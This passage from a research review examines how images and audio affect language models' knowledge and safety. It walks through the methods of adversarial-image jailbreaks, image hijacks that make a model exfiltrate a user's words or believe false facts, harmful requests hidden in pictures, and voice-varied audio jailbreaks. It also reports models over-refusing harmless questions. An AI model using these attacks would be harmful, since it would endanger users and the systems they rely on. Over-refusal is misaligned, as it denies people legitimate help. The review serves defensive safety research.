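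This could be due to the training data, since web pages contain far more posters than descriptions of them, so Aerni and colleagues ran a controlled version with two smaller open models. They taught the models to draw 600 invented people from their names, updating only the language-model part so that any new knowledge had to be in the same weights that produce words. The models drew the right hair and eyes far more often than they could correctly describe them. They did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about people they had just learned to draw. A model can evidently store what something looks like in a form it doesn't use when answering in text.

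Singh and colleagues found that a different kind of training can make the connection. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL. One copy looked at the drawings, and its weights stayed fixed. The other read only the programs, and they trained it to reproduce the first copy's internal state for the matching drawing. They never told either copy that the task was to count shapes. The second copy then got much better at counting them from the program, even in scenes with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on no more than four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples, and this is one artificial task. But it shows that the model hadn't already learned everything it could use from text, and that ordinary vision training hadn't given it the full benefit of images.

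### Whether having the image in view helps

Even if a model learns little from images that it can use in text, an image could still help it answer a question accurately. For example, a model that is shown a red car should be less likely to call it blue. This only works if the model can tell when the image is relevant.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with about 2,000 English words. Besides concreteness, they asked for ratings of imagery, which is how easily a word brings a picture to mind, on a seven-point scale. The ratings were supposed to be about the word in general, so an accompanying picture was beside the point. Each of five VLMs rated every word with no image, with a plain white one, with visual noise, with a real photograph found by searching for the word, and with a photograph that belonged to another word. These were Qwen2.5-VL's typical errors, measured as root mean square error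 in rating points:

| Words rated | No image | White image | Photo for another word | Photo for this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (concreteness) | 0.765 | 0.803 | 0.924 | 1.069 |
| Concrete (concreteness) | 1.136 | 1.277 | 1.375 | 0.821 |
| Hard to picture (imagery) | 1.641 | 1.649 | 1.533 | 2.339 |
| Easy to picture (imagery) | 1.113 | 1.209 | 1.780 | 1.006 |

Photographs matching the word improved Qwen2.5-VL's ratings of concrete words but worsened its ratings of abstract ones. The model appears to have rated the picture as well as the word. For example, people rate the concreteness of "nature" at 2.92, while Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white image and 5 with either of two photographs. Results for the other VLMs varied, but all did better on abstract and hard-to-picture words with no image or a white one than with the matching photographs.

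Showing someone a photograph suggests that it matters, so people might respond as the models did. To check, Jiang and colleagues had 50 people rate 500 of the words with either a white image or a photograph. People's ratings also rose with photographs, but they didn't lose accuracy as broadly as the models did. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant reduced its errors on words that are hard to picture, but worsened its results on concrete words, where the photographs had helped.

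This tests whether a model can ignore a picture, but it is a poor test of whether pictures keep the model's answers factual. Testing that requires a picture that is evidence for the answer and other information that contradicts it. Jiang and colleagues cite work on textual misinformation by Chi Zhang, Wenxuan Ding and others, presented at the EACL conference in 2026, among the evidence that VLMs' predictions are sensitive to conflicts between an image and other information. This sensitivity means that an image doesn't always determine the answer, and it shouldn't. A model should rely on a true photograph over a false caption, but if someone has doctored the photograph, the caption may be the better guide. A model needs some way to judge which source is more reliable, and adding a second source doesn't provide it.

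### What these studies measured, and what a direct test would need

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary questions and didn't test robustness. Qin and colleagues came close to measuring stable knowledge, because their strictest score gave credit only if a model was right at every level of a category, such as dog, canine and mammal. For the Qwen2.5 pair, the VLM's advantage was especially clear on the stricter scores. Jiang and colleagues found that irrelevant pictures often changed models' judgments. Neither study used inputs altered to cause errors or examined whether vision training changes what a model refuses to do.

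One older study, *Does language help generalization in vision models?* (Devillers, Choksi and colleagues, 2021), did include deliberate attacks, but it tested whether language improves vision models rather than whether images improve language models. Many researchers hoped at the time that language would help, because CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from 400 million captioned images, had proved unusually good at recognising new kinds of thing. The study compared CLIP and three other networks trained with language against networks trained only on images, all with much the same underlying design. The networks trained with language were no better at learning new categories from a few examples. When the researchers altered 1,000 photographs to fool the networks, CLIP and another language-trained network, VirTex, were easier to fool than the networks trained only on images.

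The comparison wasn't clean, because the vision-only networks had trained on versions of ImageNet, the collection that the test photographs came from, while CLIP had trained on other images from the internet. It also tested adding language to vision models, which may not have the same effect as adding images to language models. When Devillers and colleagues mapped how similar the networks' internal representations were, the language-trained networks lay in the same direction as networks that had been hardened against attack, but the attacks showed that they didn't share that resistance. Evidence that images have reorganised a language model's internal representations, such as Zhang and colleagues offer, therefore can't replace testing the model with attacks.

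A direct test could start with pairs of models like those of Wu and colleagues, which differ only in whether they were trained with images or with padding in their place. Researchers would give both models identical safety training, then attack them through text alone, tailoring the attacks to each model and making the same number of tries on both. Only text attacks would allow a fair comparison, because the model trained with padding can't interpret images. If attacks succeeded less often against the image-trained model, the difference would have to come from what it had learned from images.

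Researchers would need a separate comparison to measure how much accepting images increases a model's vulnerability to attack. They could attach an image encoder to the blank-trained model and count how many more attacks succeed once images are allowed. They could then attack the natively trained model through images to see whether learning from images early makes it less vulnerable to such attacks. Each condition would need several training runs because the benefits measured so far are small enough for chance to affect the results. The researchers would also need to score each kind of robustness separately.

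Even then, a result from models with 3 billion active parameters might not hold for much larger ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the advantage on text that came with images was still growing at the largest amount of compute they tried.

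## Safety training before and after vision is added

Developers teach chatbots to refuse harmful requests largely through text. When they later add vision, a model could keep those refusals, lose them, or behave better, as supporters of grounding would hope. Researchers have reported both improvement and severe loss, even after training closely related models on data from the same source.

### Two results that seem to clash

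*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that adding vision to a language model can improve its scores on tests of truthfulness and ethics. The researchers used visual instruction tuning, a form of vision-language adaptation, to train six small language models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, on 80,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about pictures. They removed the image encoder before testing, so the models worked from text alone. LLaMA-2's score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.1 points to 46.0%. Its score on Ethics, a test of basic moral concepts, rose by 19.6 points to 65.4%.

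Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They started from LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and used training data from the same project after filtering out unsafe text and pictures. The attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. On tests with images it was 96.2%, but this has no baseline because the original model couldn't take images.

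One possible explanation is that Tu and colleagues' model had no safety training to lose. Their full results provide a way to check this, because they also tuned LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna, both already trained to follow instructions. They tuned some copies by updating all the weights and others with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

| Model and tuning method | Ethics (%) | TruthfulQA, written answers (%) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) |
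|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, all weights | 45.8 → 65.4 | 32.3 → 31.5 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| LLaMA-2, LoRA | 45.8 → 46.1 | 32.3 → 37.9 | 38.9 → 46.0 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, all weights | 58.5 → 65.2 | 43.3 → 35.5 | 44.6 → 41.0 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat, LoRA | 58.5 → 58.6 | 43.3 → 44.6 | 44.6 → 44.6 |
| Vicuna, all weights | 66.6 → 60.4 | 45.4 → 29.3 | 47.0 → 35.8 |

No single copy of LLaMA-2 made both headline gains. The starting point seems to matter for truthfulness, since updating all the weights made LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna less truthful. But it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA-2 Chat's Ethics score rose by 6.7 points, while Lee and colleagues found that much the same kind of training made the same model far more likely to answer harmful requests. A model can correctly classify poisoning a neighbour as wrong and still give instructions for doing it. Neither Ethics nor TruthfulQA measures refusal,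 so Tu and colleagues' results don't show that their models were safer to use.

Adaptation also had a benefit in Lee and colleagues' results. LLaMA-2 Chat had refused 68.0% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After adaptation it refused 19.6%. So adaptation weakened refusals in general, including many that the model should never have made. The increase in attack success also depended on the test. It rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench, but from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which carries most of the weight in the average.

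### How much is ordinary fine-tuning?

These results don't show that images caused the loss, because fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken refusals, as Xiangyu Qi and others showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Lee and colleagues' text tests included no images, so the loss there must come from changes to the model's weights. To find out whether images contributed to those changes, researchers would need to train a second copy of the model on the same text without the images.

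Tu and colleagues ran this control for truthfulness and ethics by training models on the text alone. These models kept most of the improvement, and including the images added about 2.5 points on average. The researchers argue that the text is still visually grounded because it describes real images. But an eyewitness report is grounded in the same way, and the result suggests that a model can get most of the benefit from reading descriptions of what others have seen.

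The closest control for refusals comes from audio models. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) took three models that already accepted audio and trained them further on harmless spoken questions and answers. They kept the audio encoders fixed, so any change had to come from the rest of the model. On one set of harmful spoken requests, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 87.1%.

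That result depended on the choice of recordings. The researchers got 87.1% by selecting the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests, while a random quarter raised the rate only to 5.4%. Random samples did make the models less safe in most conditions, but an ordinary user should not expect a rate as high as 87.1%, which reflects an especially unlucky choice of data.

Roh and colleagues then repeated the training with transcripts of the same recordings. Kimi-Audio's training software couldn't take text alone, so they did this with the other two models, selecting the quarter of the data closest in meaning to harmful requests:

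| Model | Harmful answers before training | After training on text | After training on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 16.4% | 9.4% |

Fine-tuning on harmless audio made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while fine-tuning on the same words as text made it safer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, text did more damage than audio. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals without any sensory input, but the modality also matters, and its effect depends on the model. Two models are too few to show which pattern is more common. All three models in the experiment could already process audio, so it tests the effect of further training rather than of adding a sense.

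Researchers disagree about why adding vision weakens a language model's safety training. Pantazopoulos and others concluded in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) that visual instruction tuning damages the guardrails the model already had. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (2024) attributes the problem to the images in the input instead. It compared the internal vectors of three tuned models with those of the language models they came from, and found that the tuned models still largely separated safe text from unsafe text. The separation was much weaker when an image came with the text.

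But a model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both. Roh and colleagues think this happened in their audio models, where fine-tuning suppressed the internal signal for refusing but left the models able to recognise harm. Their measurement of that signal is unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, because they found it by comparing requests the original model refused with requests it answered, and it had answered only one. Better evidence comes from a simpler test, in which they added a written instruction to refuse harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers on the same requests fell to nearly zero, so the models could evidently still recognise such requests.

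Lee and colleagues looked for the source of the safety loss inside LLaMA-2 Chat. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as important for refusing, and vision training considerably changed the model's internal states in those layers. Keeping them fixed during vision training reduced the loss of safety, while fixing other layers didn't help in the same way. But most of the improvement was on text, and the gain was modest when the request came with an image.

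### What an attached image changes

Some models refuse a harmful request in text but answer it when a picture is attached, with no change to their weights. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with requests that could be answered without the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early adapted model, gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests in text, 61.5% with the original pictures, and 56.9% with a blank image. A blank image has no misleading content, so the presence of an image must account for most of the difference.

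One proposed explanation for why attaching an image weakens safety training is that it shifts the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it processes an input. Text alone produces hidden states in one region, and text with an image produces them in another. The language model learned to refuse while its hidden states were in the text region, so that training has less effect outside it.

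To test this, they calculated how a meaningless image changes the hidden state and then reversed the change:

h* = hₒ + α(hₜ − h𝒸)

Here hₒ, hₜ and h𝒸 are the hidden states for the request with its original image, the text alone, and the text with a meaningless image, and α sets the strength of the correction. The version that calculated a separate correction for each request reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2% without retraining, but lowered its scores on two tests of ordinary ability by about two points each.

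Undoing the shift restores most of the refusals, which is good evidence that the shift contributes to the problem. But the two ability tests weren't designed to detect refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the correction may also have made the model refuse more of these questions.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that adding an image makes a model more likely to classify a request internally as safe. The model classified about 70% of unsafe requests with images this way. But *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that images can also push a model towards refusal, whether or not they are harmful. Adding an image can therefore make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

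Attaching a blank image can make newer models refuse more harmless questions. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about deception or harassment that sounded harmful but weren't. With the image attached, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 11% to 34%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. On ordinary requests, only Flash-Lite became noticeably more likely to refuse.

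The blank image also reduced Claude's rate of harmful answers from 18% to zero on a matching set of harmful requests. But it raised the rate for Pixtral-12B, an open model, from 48% to 81% on another set of requests.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out the extra length of the input as the cause in one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding equally long passages of irrelevant text didn't raise refusals. The picture's properties also mattered, even when they were unrelated to the request. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black rectangle than with a white one of the same size.

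Being more careful whenever a user attaches an image could be justified if images really do accompany riskier requests, but caution that depends on the colour of a blank rectangle is much harder to justify. A model that refuses more often may give fewer harmful answers, but its safety behaviour isn't robust if an irrelevant image can change its decision.

### Repairs and what they cost

The extra caution could come from attempts to fix the problem. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) tested a model fine-tuned on VLGuard, a collection of safety examples with images. The model refused 17.6% of a set of harmless instructions in text, 32.6% when they came with harmless pictures, and 42.2% when they came with a white image. It seems to have learned to treat pictures themselves as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues couldn't examine how companies trained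 Claude or GPT-4o-mini, so this is only a possible explanation for those models.

Lee and colleagues compared mixing VLGuard into LLaMA-2 Chat's vision training with adding it afterwards as a separate stage. The table gives attack success rates on text and image tests, the share of harmless questions refused, and average accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures.

| Version of LLaMA-2 Chat | Text attacks | Image attacks | Harmless refusals | Accuracy |
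|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| With vision, no repair | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |

Mixing the safety examples into the vision training fixed most of the failures with images but few of those with text. Adding them after the vision training fixed both, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions. The original chat model had refused only about five points fewer, so the added safety training mostly restored an earlier tendency to refuse too much. Someone already using the version with vision would still see many more refusals.

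The fall in accuracy to 42.3% is also misleading, because it comes mainly from one of the three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two scores fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. MME asks yes/no questions, so a score of 2% is far worse than guessing and suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, not that it could no longer interpret pictures. Liu and colleagues also tested LLaVA with VLGuard training added afterwards. This version gave almost no unsafe answers, lost less than a point on one ability test and improved on the other.

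Safety training can still reduce a model's general ability. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* found drops of up to about 17% after VLGuard training, compared with about 1% on average after safety training on text alone. But text-only safety training doesn't always protect against requests with images. Lee and colleagues trained another adapted model, Tulu-2-VL, on people's preferences between text answers. The success rate of text attacks fell from 64.7% to 40.9%, but the rate for attacks with images fell only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Training on preference data that included images reduced the rates to 19.5% for text attacks and 14.0% for attacks with images, but the model then refused 42.0% of harmless questions, up from 14.4%.

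They recommend averaging the weights of two models, one trained for safety and the other for conversations about images. An average in which the safety model counted for 40% kept attack success low and lost little accuracy. They chose that proportion using a score that combined attack success and accuracy but left out refusals of harmless questions, which had been the main drawback of their most effective fix.

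### Refusing in words but not with a box

Some vision-language models can do visual grounding, which means answering with a point or a box on the picture. Robots and software that clicks on a screen can use these answers to act, so a harmful answer can lead directly to a harmful action.

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. The requests in each pair shared a picture and a purpose, but one asked for an answer in words and the other for a point or a box. For example, a model refused to say which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure someone nearby, but drew a box when asked to mark it.

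All five models tested refused less often when asked to point or draw. On average, refusals fell from 62.9% to 19.4% on requests for direct harm, from 75.9% to 16.7% on questions that invited social stereotypes, and from 43.8% to 12.7% on dangerous instructions for robots. Nearly 95% of the pairs concerned stereotypes and only 164 concerned robots, so there is much less evidence about physical danger than the total number of pairs suggests.

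Both requests in each pair came with the same image, so attaching an image can't explain this gap. The models had learned to refuse in one form of answer but didn't reliably refuse in another. VisionReasoner-7B, for example, writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the stereotype questions, it favoured refusal in its reasoning 64.5% of the time, yet it marked someone or something in the picture in over 99% of its answers.

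A model that has to answer with a box might have no way to refuse, so Shayegani and colleagues also told four of the models that they could refuse by returning placeholder coordinates. Some of the four then refused more often, but all of them still refused less often when answering with boxes than when answering in words.

Refusal training worked much better when the examples were pointing and drawing requests. After training on refusals to questions only, Qwen3-VL-8B complied with harmful requests to draw boxes even more often than before. After training on refusals to pointing and drawing requests only, it refused more often in both forms. The comparison isn't quite even, because the pointing version had 100 refusal examples and the question version had 20. Still, those 20 were enough to increase the model's refusals in words on two of the three sets.

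The full repair trained the model on both kinds of refusal, along with harmless requests and ordinary pointing exercises. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on requests to draw boxes for direct harm, and from 4.9% to 68.9% on dangerous robot instructions, which weren't in the training data. Its ability to point at things was unchanged. On a separate test of harmless questions, its refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7%, and it reached 55.0% when the researchers left out the safety-related examples that asked for answers in words.

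This matters for the grounding argument because pointing at the right object is a real connection between words and things. A model can point correctly, and even recognise that a request is harmful, without its refusals carrying over to what it points at.

### Models trained on images and text together

The large losses in LLaVA and LLaMA-2 Chat come from vision-language adaptation, so native multimodal training might avoid them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared six adapted models with four that their developers release as natively multimodal. They measured how often each refused harmful requests, with different images or none:

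| Model | Type | No image | Blank image | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapted | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Adapted | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Native | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Native | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Native | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% |

The adapted Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals are about as stable as Qwen3.5-9B's, so native training isn't necessary for stable refusals. It isn't sufficient either, because GLM-4.1V became less likely to refuse when a harmful image was attached. None of the ten models shows a collapse like LLaVA's. The tests used requests that models usually refuse in text, so these figures are weak evidence about borderline cases.

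Li and colleagues also tested requests in which only the picture was harmful. They asked each model to list the steps for the activity shown, but didn't name the activity. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the time when the picture showed something harmful, while GLM-4.1V refused only 10.4%. Every model, adapted or native, refused more often when the picture contained harmful words than when it depicted harm. This may be partly because a photograph can be more ambiguous than a sentence.

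The models' refusals depended heavily on a small set of neurons, 48 to 130 per model, that Li and colleagues had found using text. Suppressing these neurons lowered refusals by about 20 points on average, even when only the picture was harmful. When the researchers repeated the search with harmful images, they found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect on new images. They found none in Gemma-4, although it refused most of the harmful pictures used in the search. Li and colleagues conclude that the response to visual harm is spread across many parts of the network in both native and adapted models.

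This is evidence against the idea that native training automatically gives a model one concept of harm that covers both words and pictures. But the models differ in size, data and safety training, and a model can be called "native" regardless of how much of its training was on text, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of native training.

Aerni and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Janus-Pro, an open model that handles text and images as a single sequence of tokens and can produce either. They trained the model to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. Across several training runs, all but one of the resulting models never refused when the request used a rare expression for feet. The models could still draw feet, and their learned refusal depended on the wording of the request.

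## Attack experiments through images and sound

Zhang and colleagues' blank rectangles changed what models refused, though they weren't designed to. An attacker, by contrast, searches for the picture that changes a model's answer most. Some attacks succeed because the model misreads the picture. Others succeed because the model reads the picture correctly and then fails to refuse, and better perception would not stop those.

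### Why small changes to pixels add up

Suppose that a simple model scores how much an image looks like a stop sign. It multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who may change each value by at most e can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by:

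e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If every weight is 0.001 in size and e is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, the score can change by up to 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7, even though no single value moves it by more than about 0.00003.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by 8/255 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.012. The chosen change moves it nearly 400 times as far. This is why a model that works on grainy photographs may still fail on one that someone has altered on purpose.

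The same arithmetic applies to sound. At a common rate of 16,000 samples a second, ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 values, about as many as the image.

Text changes only in whole tokens, so an attacker can replace "dog" with "cat" but can't make it slightly more like "cat". *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares how many possible inputs an attacker can choose from in images and in text. MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, turns an image into the equivalent of 32 tokens. There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible input images, but only 10¹²⁸ strings of 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

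Nobody could search through either set, so those totals matter less than they seem to. The attacker's main advantage with images is being able to change pixel values gradually. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate, for all the pixels at once, how to change each one to bring the output closer to the one they want. With text, the same calculation only identifies token swaps that might help, and the attacker has to try them. When Qi and colleagues ran both searches towards the same goal, the text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended further from it.

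In a vision-language model, unlike in a single weighted sum, the effect of each pixel depends on the others. A direction that works for a tiny change may therefore stop working for a larger one, and attackers have to recalculate as they go. More freedom also doesn't always help the attacker, contrary to what the linear picture implies. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that the success rate of their jailbreak images rose from 8% to 92% when they raised the limit from 2 to 8 brightness steps per value, but was only 64% with no limit. They suspect that the larger changes made the model produce the opening words of a compliant answer without going on to answer. The weighted sum explains how faint changes can have a large effect, but it isn't enough to predict how well a particular model will resist them.

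### The first demonstrations

Qi and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda until MiniGPT-4 became more likely to produce 66 hateful sentences. They then showed the model this panda together with 40 harmful requests and read its answers themselves. MiniGPT-4 complied with requests for attacks on particular groups 26.2% of the time with the unaltered panda and 61.5% with a slightly altered one. On requests about violence and crime, compliance rose from 50.1% to 80.0%. None of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime, so the picture had apparently weakened the model's refusals in general.

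Before the attack, MiniGPT-4 already helped with half of the requests about violence, so there was little resistance to weaken. But Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. They prompted it with the openings of passages chosen to provoke toxic text, and the attack raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3%.

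Bailey and colleagues, who first released their results in the same year, wanted closer control. They attacked a similar LLaVA model with four aims, which were to make it:

- output one exact sentence that invited the user to download a file
- copy the user's words into a command that would email them to the attacker
- answer harmful requests
- believe that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

At their best settings, the images worked every time for the first two aims and 92% of the time for the third, compared with 4% for an unaltered photograph.

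The Eiffel Tower attack is the most relevant to the hope that images will give models a stable view of the world. A single image overrode what the model had learned about Paris. The model said the tower was in Rome and, when asked which river ran beside it, named the Tiber. This was also the hardest of the four attacks. It succeeded on 85% of questions when the researchers could change the pixels without limit, but on only 5% when they had to keep the changes within 8 brightness steps.

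### Misperception and missing refusals

PaliGemma 2's answer of "go" to the altered traffic light was a failure of perception. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tests two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, for the same kind of failure. Both answered a standard set of questions about images less accurately when the images were altered. Llama was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack. Being good at ordinary questions about images evidently doesn't make a model hard to fool. Safety training plays no part in this result, since the questions were harmless and the answers were just wrong.

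A model can also perceive an image accurately and do something it would have refused if asked in plain words. This kind of attack depends on that accuracy, because the model has to understand the request before it can carry it out.

The jailbreak images from 2023 are harder to classify. The attack could work even if MiniGPT-4 still recognized the panda, but the encoder must have turned two nearly identical panda images into vectors different enough to change the answer. An encoder that gave almost the same vectors for both would have blocked the attack, so this was a failure of perception, even though it affected the model's refusals. However, some of the images started from random noise and had no real content for the model to misidentify. It is less clear that better perception would help against those.

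Jain and colleagues sort the 65 studies in their 2026 survey by the attacker's goal. In 20 the goal was to cause wrong answers, in 21 to get past safety training, in 14 to make the model follow the attacker's instructions and in 11 to corrupt its training, with one study counted twice. Better perception could prevent more than just the attacks aimed at wrong answers, because an attacker can also exploit a fault in the encoder to get past refusals, as in the panda example.

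According to the survey, part of the problem is that developers often reuse an encoder that was trained on images alone and still has its old weaknesses. Changes that fool an ordinary image classifier can therefore fool the encoder too, and the language model then reasons from wrong information. The survey covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out the newest attacks, many of which first appear as preprints.

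### Harmful requests conveyed in pictures

In May 2026, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues published *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, the clearest test so far of whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse them in pictures. They took requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and conveyed the harmful part through images in four ways. They wrote the request in invented symbols with a key, replaced a dangerous object with an ordinary one in a scene that revealed the original, replaced a harmful word with a harmless one on something like a book cover, or made picture riddles whose answers supplied the missing words. None of these methods needed access to the models' weights.

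The study is unusually useful because it also includes text versions of the attacks. The two kinds of replacement share one text version. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the models tested. An attack counts as a success if any of several tries worked.

| Attack | As text | As images | Models on which images did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols with a key | 48.8% | 55.8% | 4 of 6 |
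| Replaced objects | 28.6% | 31.7% | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced words | 28.6% | 36.4% | 4 of 6 |
| Riddles | 49.2% | 29.4% | 0 of 5 |

Azulay and colleagues stress that the symbols worked 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 as images but only 10.7% of the time as text. That is the study's largest advantage for images. Images did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons and text in 12, so the study doesn't establish that models are generally more vulnerable to images. With the riddles, for example, Claude complied 39.6% of the time with text and 13.8% with images. The study does establish that text-based safety training doesn't reliably cover images, because some models that mostly resisted a request in text complied with the same request in images.

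Attack success depended far more on the model than on the modality. The text version of the symbols succeeded 5.7% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 89.3% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash. The image version succeeded only 8.2% of the time on GPT-5.2, so accepting images had not removed the model's resistance.

The picture riddles may have produced weak results only because models misunderstood them more often than the written ones, and so couldn't provide what the user wanted. Azulay and colleagues warn that these attacks may work better as models get better at interpreting images. Like the chatbot that could read a forbidden word drawn with keyboard characters, such models would be more vulnerable unless their refusals improved as well.

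Azulay and colleagues also examined a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as it processed scenes with a replaced object. The words favoured in its middle layers still included the dangerous object, although the picture showed a harmless one. Yet the internal signal for refusing was much weaker than with an openly harmful picture. The model seems to have inferred what the scene implied without this registering as a reason to refuse. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model that wasn't among the six they attacked.

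One defence against this kind of attack, which takes fairly little computing, is a separate filter that reads the model's answer and ignores the picture. This can work because a harmful answer usually comes out as ordinary text, however the request was made. Azulay and colleagues ran a small filter model over the answers to the symbol attack, and it flagged most of the harmful ones and rarely flagged refusals. That is encouraging, but refusals are easy to recognise as safe. A company would also need to know how often the filter blocked useful answers to harmless questions, and how well it worked when an attacker asked for the answer in code.

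An output filter also doesn't catch misperception. When a car's model answers "go" at a red light, the word itself is harmless, and nobody could tell it was wrong without seeing the light.

The attack success rates depend on three language models used as judges, which rated each answer and all agreed 84.3% of the time. When they disagreed, the researchers used the less harmful rating. The rates also count all harmful answers equally. One of GPT-5.2's failures was a list of tools for collecting email addresses from websites, which is much less dangerous than a plan to smuggle a bomb.

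### Attacks through sound

An attacker using speech can vary both the words and how they are spoken. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a review that includes its own experiment. They converted 100 harmful requests to speech and played them to ten open models, first unaltered and then with five kinds of attack. They also tested two defences, a guard model that screens the audio beforehand and a written instruction to be careful. The bottom row of the table shows the share of 100 harmless requests that the models refused.

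| Spoken input | No defence | Guard model | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak wording read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request set in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried in harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voice, accent or language | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Varied speed, pitch or noise | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
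| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

Varying the voice was the most effective attack. The guard model stopped nearly all the jailbreaks that someone simply read aloud, but it barely reduced the success of voice variation. The attacked model's refusals appear to depend on who seems to be speaking. The model probably recognized the words correctly, because it could not have answered a request it had misrecognized.

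The 45.8% overstates the difference between voices and stories. Feng and colleagues counted the voice attack as successful if any one of several recordings worked, but they didn't give the story attack the same selection of recordings. They also varied the language, and translating a request changes its words as well as its sound. A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of tries and test accents separately from languages.

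They describe earlier studies with similar results. A 2025 study by Roh and others found that spoken jailbreaks in several languages and accents worked better than written ones, and that synthetic non-native accents worked better than native ones. An earlier study by Feng found that moderately expressed emotion got more harmful answers. Other researchers have altered the waveform itself in ways they describe as imperceptible, much as Qi and colleagues altered the panda image. Studies of human listeners would have to establish whether people can hear these changes.

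The review can't show how much risk sound adds, because the ten models received only audio. Without a test of the same attacks in writing, the stories may have succeeded partly or entirely because of their wording. The defences also had serious drawbacks. The written instruction reduced the voice attack's success rate to 9.8%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

### Whether an attack on one model works on another

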